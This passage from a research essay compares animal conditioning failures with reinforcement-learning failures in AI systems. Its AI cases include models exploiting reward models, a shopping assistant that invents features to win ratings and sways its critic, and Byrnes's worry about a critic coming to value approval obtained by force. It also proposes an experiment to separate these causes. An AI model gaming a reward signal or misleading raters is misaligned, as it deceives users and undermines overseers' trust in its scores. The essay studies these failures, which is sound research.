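| Pigs and raccoons with coins | Right prediction, wrong action | Coins did lead to food, and the trouble began after the animals had learned the task |
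| Pigeons on an omission schedule | Right prediction, wrong action | In the model, pecking continues when every estimate is correct |
| Sign-tracking rats | Right prediction, wrong action | The lever does predict food, and approaching it does harm only when the rules change |
| Salt-starved rats | None | The rats approached the lever at once, although a stored value would have kept them away |
| Pigeons fed on a timer | Prior disposition | Much the same searching appeared whatever the experimenters rewarded |
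| Game-playing agent on a ladder | A step paid as an end | The reward model scored the top rung as if it were rewarding in itself |
| Language models given random rewards | Prior disposition | Qwen wrote more code although the rewards did not depend on it |
| Shopping assistant | Wrong prediction | Customers' ratings averaged 0.97 and their benefit −0.71 |
| Models that exploit a reward model | Wrong prediction | Scores kept rising after true quality had stopped rising |

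Some cases involve more than one fault. A pig roots a coin instead of pecking it because of a disposition it had before training. The ladder agent's reward model probably also gave the reward for the key too early. The word "outweigh" is slightly too strong for the pigeons fed on a timer and for Qwen, because nothing in their training opposed what they already tended to do.

### Shared mechanisms and shared appearances

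Prior dispositions are the only cause of misbehavior that appears in both the animal and the AI cases. The cases in which a correct prediction leads to the wrong action all involve animals, and those in which the score is wrong, or rewards an intermediate step as if it were the goal, all involve AI systems.

One way to check this sorting is to imagine retraining each learner with a perfect critic. The ladder agent should go on to the key and the shopping assistant should stop inventing features, but the pigeon would keep pecking. An agent standing on a ladder and a rat biting a lever are therefore less alike than they look.

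Animals and trained models learn alike in some ways, most clearly in blocking, where both rats and Brown and Young's agents learned little from a redundant cue.

The sign-tracking rat and the ladder agent's reward model also both assign value to an object regardless of the situation. Letting the value vary with the situation removed sign-tracking in simulations, and a similar change might help a reward model that receives only the last few images of a game.

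Like the extensively trained rat, the key-collecting agent seems to repeat an action because it worked before. This is probably the most useful parallel for trained models, because such repetition can occur even when the reward is correct and no critic is present.

The timer-fed pigeons and Qwen share a fault but probably not a mechanism, because regular food seems to set off the pigeon's search directly.

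### When a prior disposition wins

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured when reinforcement learning overcomes a prior disposition. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games they had generated, so they knew exactly what habits the models should start with.

In a typical game, a key opens a locked chest 80 percent of the time. Some chests have changed, however, and only a hammer will open them. After k failures with the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

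π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

Here ν is the share of chests that have changed, and 0.2 is the chance that the key fails by bad luck. If ν is 5 percent, the probability that a chest has changed is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. Switching to the hammer is better once this probability passes about 44 percent, so the best player switches after two failures.

| Failures with the key | Probability that the chest has changed (%) | Chose hammer before reinforcement learning (%) | Chose hammer afterwards (%) |
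|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 10 |
| 2 | 57 | 56 | 77 |

Reinforcement learning strengthened whichever choice brought more reward, even the less familiar one, but only if the model already tried the hammer often enough. When the original games showed the switch from the key to the hammer in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, the model learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts. When they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model learned it in none of 90 runs. Training then made the switch even rarer, because it kept rewarding the key.

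The training method was a form of GRPO, so a group of attempts teaches the switch only if at least one of them uses the hammer and wins. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of such groups. With about 35 groups, a run had even odds of learning the switch, and with about 80 it had a 90 percent chance, although the threshold varied with the training settings. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had found before.

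This also explains why large groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Suppose 5 percent of chests have changed. In groups of 4, 102,400 attempts cover 25,600 chests, including about 1,280 changed ones from which the switch could be learned. In groups of 256, they cover only 400 chests, including about 20 changed ones. In the experiment, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

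These were very small models in one kind of puzzle. Still, the result makes it plausible that a language model might keep an old habit because it rarely tries anything else. That can't explain the pigeons on the omission schedule, since most of them held back from pecking on many trials and got food each time, but still went on pecking.

### Which differences matter

In animals, value can directly trigger approach behavior. Language models normally lack this link, but engineers can build one, as Shan and colleagues did in their navigation agents. The difference therefore comes from how current models are designed.

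Animals also keep encountering real rewards, while a frozen reward model's scores never change, which helps explain why the ladder agent stayed where it was. However, a language model trained on automatically checked answers also learns from real outcomes, and a pigeon can keep acting in a way that loses it real food. Real outcomes can correct a wrong prediction, but they can't fix a link that turns a correct prediction into the wrong action.

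The salt-starved rats changed their response as soon as their bodies changed, but only for a need that evolution had prepared them for. A language model has no such needs. Its prompt can describe almost any kind of change, but the model may not act on that information. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a new task partway through an old one. After further training, the agents more often repeated an action that suited only the old task.

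Policy training searches for high scores much more intensively than an animal does in its lifetime. The puzzle experiments suggest a limit on this search, since training can't reinforce a way of exploiting the reward model until some attempt happens to find it. But longer training makes finding one more likely, just as it made models more likely to learn the rare switch, so an exploit that is absent from a short run may appear in a long one.

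The shopping assistant could also influence its critic, which none of the animals could do, though addictive drugs are a partial exception. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes how these drugs act on the brain's own signals of value, making it overvalue whatever is associated with the drug. The animal still needs a supply of the drug, however, and it has not persuaded anyone.

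An animal's innate responses usually help it in the wild, because natural selection favored them for their results. A language model's initial habits come from text. Many work well because people often write down methods that succeed, but nothing selected them for how well they work for the model. For example, writing code helped Qwen, but one OLMo model did worse when it used code.

Of these differences, the intensity of the search and the learner's influence over its critic probably matter most for AI. They produce failures not seen in any of the five animal cases, and these failures can get worse as the policy becomes more capable.

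### Is there one mechanism of proxy failure?

John and colleagues argue that a single mechanism connects failures in brains, institutions, ecosystems and AI. They describe a regulator that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting according to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty.

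There is pressure toward such a failure whenever a proxy determines who or what gets rewarded and can be raised in ways that do not serve the goal, even if nobody cheats on purpose. In the brain, dopamine serves as a proxy for value, and plans and habits compete to be reinforced by it. A drug raises dopamine without serving the body's needs. The best argument for this view is that it assumes little about the learner, which makes it easy to apply to a neural network.

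The two conditions do not guarantee harm, as John and colleagues acknowledge. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simple example. Suppose the true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, but someone maximizes only x. Neither quantity can fall below 0, and limited resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Maximizing x drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25. The true value falls from 6 to about 4.25 for a person who started with x = 3 and y = 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, for a person who started with x = 2 and y = 2. Maximizing the proxy eliminates the quantity it leaves out, but the effect on the true value depends on the starting point and on how far that quantity can fall.

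The idea of proxy failure fits the shopping assistant and the models that exploit reward models very well, but it fits the pigeon badly. In a proxy failure, the learner finds a way to raise the proxy. When a pigeon pecks under an omission schedule, it loses food, which lowers the value of the key, so pecking lowers both the goal and the proxy. The mechanism that John and colleagues describe may operate in both brains and machines without causing most of the animal misbehavior.

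### Correcting or editing the critic

Byrnes is more interested in future AI than in current language models. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers a "brain-like" system that plans with a world model and uses a critic to judge its plans. One learning process keeps improving the world model, and another keeps adjusting the critic to match the reward function.

Correcting the critic too much is dangerous because every reward function has errors, and a critic that closely matches the reward function will learn to assign high value to whatever exploits those errors, such as approval obtained by force. Stopping the corrections at some point could prevent this, but the system's goals would then depend on the order of its earlier experiences and might generalize poorly to ideas it first has after the corrections stop.

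Byrnes thinks human compassion may involve a selective version of this remedy. He suggests that the brain learns to detect other people when they are physically present and stops updating the detector when they are absent, so it still responds to the thought of someone far away. This could explain why people would refuse to destroy a distant planet for a trivial benefit, even if nobody would find out. He offers this idea as part of a simplified hypothesis and does not claim a general solution.

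Byrnes's best argument is that continued learning from a flawed reward pushes a system steadily toward the reward's flaws. The experiments on reward models support this, but they also show that it matters which part of the system stops learning. Ibarz and colleagues got lasting failures when they froze the reward model and kept training the policy, which left the reward model's errors in place as a target for the policy. Byrnes's remedy would instead freeze the critic that judges plans, so that it stops moving toward the errors in the reward.

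Changing the amount of correction would not help a system built like the simulated pigeon, because its critic is already accurate. A designer of a brain-like system would have to check both whether the critic is accurate and how value affects choice.

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain, suggests that developers could find and adjust an AI system's critic, the part that estimates how good a plan or idea is. They could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then raise the critic's value for whatever ideas were active. If the critic judged the system's plans and trained its habits, this one change could influence much of its behavior. Herd acknowledges that developers would still have to decide what to value, find the right ideas inside the system, and prevent the values from shifting later.

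One commenter objected that most people don't want to take heroin, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. The commenter attributed this reluctance to the actor, which has learned from a lifetime of other experiences. Herd replied that the critic can also assign a very negative value to the predicted results of addiction, and that the critic trained the actor.

The experiments support each side in different situations. The salt-starved rats show that a new evaluation can change behavior immediately, as Herd's proposal requires. But the extensively trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, and the trained agent in *CoinRun* ran past the place to which its critic assigned the highest value. Editing a critic is likely to work only if the system uses the critic when choosing actions, or if developers retrain the policy afterward.

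### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's behavior without usually becoming its goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without reward. The argument applies to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which change a policy according to the rewards its actions receive.

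Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it does not automatically try to press the button. Turner adds that the mathematical guarantees of finding the best policy require an agent to explore much more thoroughly than a real agent would; people, for example, can learn a great deal from reward without ever trying cocaine.

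Several of the experiments fit this view. The key collector pursued keys that earned nothing, and the puzzle-solving models could not learn from successes they never had. The Brelands' pigs were not reward optimizers either, since they played with their coins while going hungry. But moderately trained rats stop working for food they no longer want, so an animal can pursue an outcome as well as repeat an action.

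A commenter who partly agreed with Turner pointed out that reinforcement learning still searches for policies that receive a lot of reward. This search is enough to cause many of the AI failures. The ladder agent stayed on the rung because training reinforced standing there, and it did not need to care about its score to do so. Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximize and concentrate on what training builds inside the agent. But even if no agent ever wants reward, errors in the reward matter whenever training finds and strengthens behavior that exploits them.

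### Conditioning tests on artificial agents

Animal laboratories use omission schedules, devaluation (making the outcome worthless), and a test that breaks the link between action and reward by delivering rewards whatever the learner does. All three could help distinguish these faults.

Dayan, Lesaint and their colleagues have tested omission schedules on simulated pigeons, but they designed those programs to imitate pigeons. The closest test on a language model is probably by Yang and colleagues, who penalized unnecessary searches and almost eliminated them. A true omission schedule would have cancelled the whole reward, but the result suggests that the searching was a learned habit that a direct penalty could correct, unlike the persistent pecking of some pigeons.

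*Predictive representations* (2024) notes that rats tend to adjust their behavior in devaluation tests after moderate training and also in complex tasks. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on language agents. They kept the situation the same but changed the task so that the recorded next action was wrong. For instance, if the recorded action on a shopping page was to select blue, the new task might ask for red. The table shows how often agents still chose the old action.

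| Model and training | Household tasks, before and after (%) | Science tasks, before and after (%) | Shopping, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitating recorded actions | 0.6, 14.3 | 0.6, 6.6 | 7.4, 12.0 |
| Ministral-8B, imitating recorded actions | 6.0, 55.0 | 2.2, 33.1 | 4.9, 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 1.4, 12.6 | 0.5, 2.6 | 10.0, 34.8 |

The old action became more common in 20 of 21 combinations of model and task type, across seven models that learned by imitation. One agent correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, but then put the one it was holding in a drawer. As with the planner in the model of persistent pigeons, the correct information did not determine the action.

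The test changes the instructions rather than the worth of an outcome the agent has learned to obtain, so it isn't quite devaluation. Imitation also involves no reward, so the habit can't have come from a critic. In most comparisons, the agents still avoided the old action in a large majority of responses. Liu and colleagues also reduced the problem by adding training that lowered the probability of some poor responses under a different task. In shopping, the old action fell from 34.8 to 28.4 percent.

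In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) rewarded an artificial agent for pressing a lever, then gave it rewards whether or not it pressed. The agent had a simple network for its default behavior and another that could override the default but incurred a penalty for doing so. The longer the first stage had lasted, the more slowly the agent stopped pressing, as in rats. The simple network had gradually learned the habit, which raised the penalty for departing from it. Removing the simple network reduced this effect.

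Language-model training also penalizes departures from a reference policy, but the reference model usually stays fixed, while this agent's default network learned the new habit.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tests this more directly by adapting a classic experiment on pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but could not control them. Most of the partners later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided.

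Schulz used pairs of identical copies of a small Qwen model that had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a simple game. One copy usually got a reward for this answer. The other received the same sequence of rewards whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 for answering B first. The first copy gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the second in only 634. So random rewards don't always preserve a habit, because even a small, steady penalty can change it.

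The copies with control later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs. Those without control learned about as fast as copies that had received no reward training, so most of the difference came from the benefit of having control. The dogs showed the opposite pattern, since the partners did worse than dogs that had never received shocks.

In a second experiment, both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. Only one copy's rewards consistently followed a particular answer, and that copy again learned faster, in all 16 pairs. Control itself may not explain the difference. Consistent rewards push a model in one direction rather than many, and Schulz leaves open whether that alone would be enough.

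Language models pose a further problem because, unlike rats, they may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) reviewed 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had tested whether the model was just continuing a description like those in its training text. One way to check is to give a written account of the experimental training to a copy of the model that has not undergone it. If that copy behaves like the trained one, the training may have had no effect beyond what a description can produce.

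Schulz and Scheuber also recommend experiments in which rival explanations predict different results. For decades, researchers said the helpless dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another possibility was that passivity is the default, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both explanations fit the dogs' behavior. Experimenters distinguished between them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second explanation.

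### An experiment to separate the explanations

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent to compare two theories of compulsive behavior. They would compare short with long training and then disable the agent's habits, if it has a separable component for them. Adding an omission schedule and several sources of reward would also allow a comparison of the faults in the nine cases.

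The agent could play an invented text game with a lamp and a hatch. At first it must touch the lit lamp and then wait at the hatch to receive a token. Later, touching the lamp cancels the token, and the agent has to go straight to the hatch. The experimenter trains four copies of the same model under the first rule:

- The outcome copy gets a reward whenever a token arrives.
- The reward-model copy gets its reward from a frozen reward model, which learned under the first rule and sees only the part of the game before the token arrives.
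- The random-reward copy gets as many rewards as the outcome copy, but they have no connection with the lamp or its actions.
- The value-link copy learns from tokens, but the learned value of the lit lamp also makes it more likely to touch the lamp, as in the pigeon model.

When the rule changes, all four continue training with the same source of reward as before. If an agent keeps touching the lamp, the explanations make different predictions.

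| Explanation | Expected result after the rule changes | Change that should reduce touching |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model credits touching | The reward-model copy keeps touching as often as before | Retrain the reward model under the new rule |
| The policy has a learned habit | Touching fades in the outcome copy, more slowly after long training | Continue training on real outcomes |
| The model had a prior disposition | The random-reward copy also touches the lamp often | Replace the lamp with an object that people rarely describe touching |
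| Value acts directly on choice | Touching settles at a steady level in the value-link copy, even when its estimates are correct | Remove the link |

With the settings used earlier for a very persistent pigeon, the value-link copy would still touch the lamp in about 62 percent of games. More than one explanation may be true, so comparing the copies is more informative than looking at any one copy alone. For example, if the outcome copy touched the lamp more often than the random-reward copy, that would be evidence of a learned habit.

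Before changing the rule, the experimenter should also tell separate copies of the trained model that tokens are now worthless, and record their choices without further training. A copy that plans should stop collecting tokens, while one with a strong habit should continue. Testing an untrained copy that has read a full record of the training would show how much of the result a description alone can produce.

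Each copy also has to try going straight to the hatch often enough to discover that it works. Otherwise, a policy that never found the better action could seem to have an unbreakable habit. The experimenter could estimate the number of successful groups in advance, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did, and extend the training if there are too few.

An experimenter would need a full record of the agent's actions, not just a count of touches, to tell whether it had lost interest in the lamp or had only found a way to stay near it that lost less reward. Like the rats that switched from biting the lever to sniffing it, the agent might stop touching the lamp but spend several steps examining it before going to the hatch.
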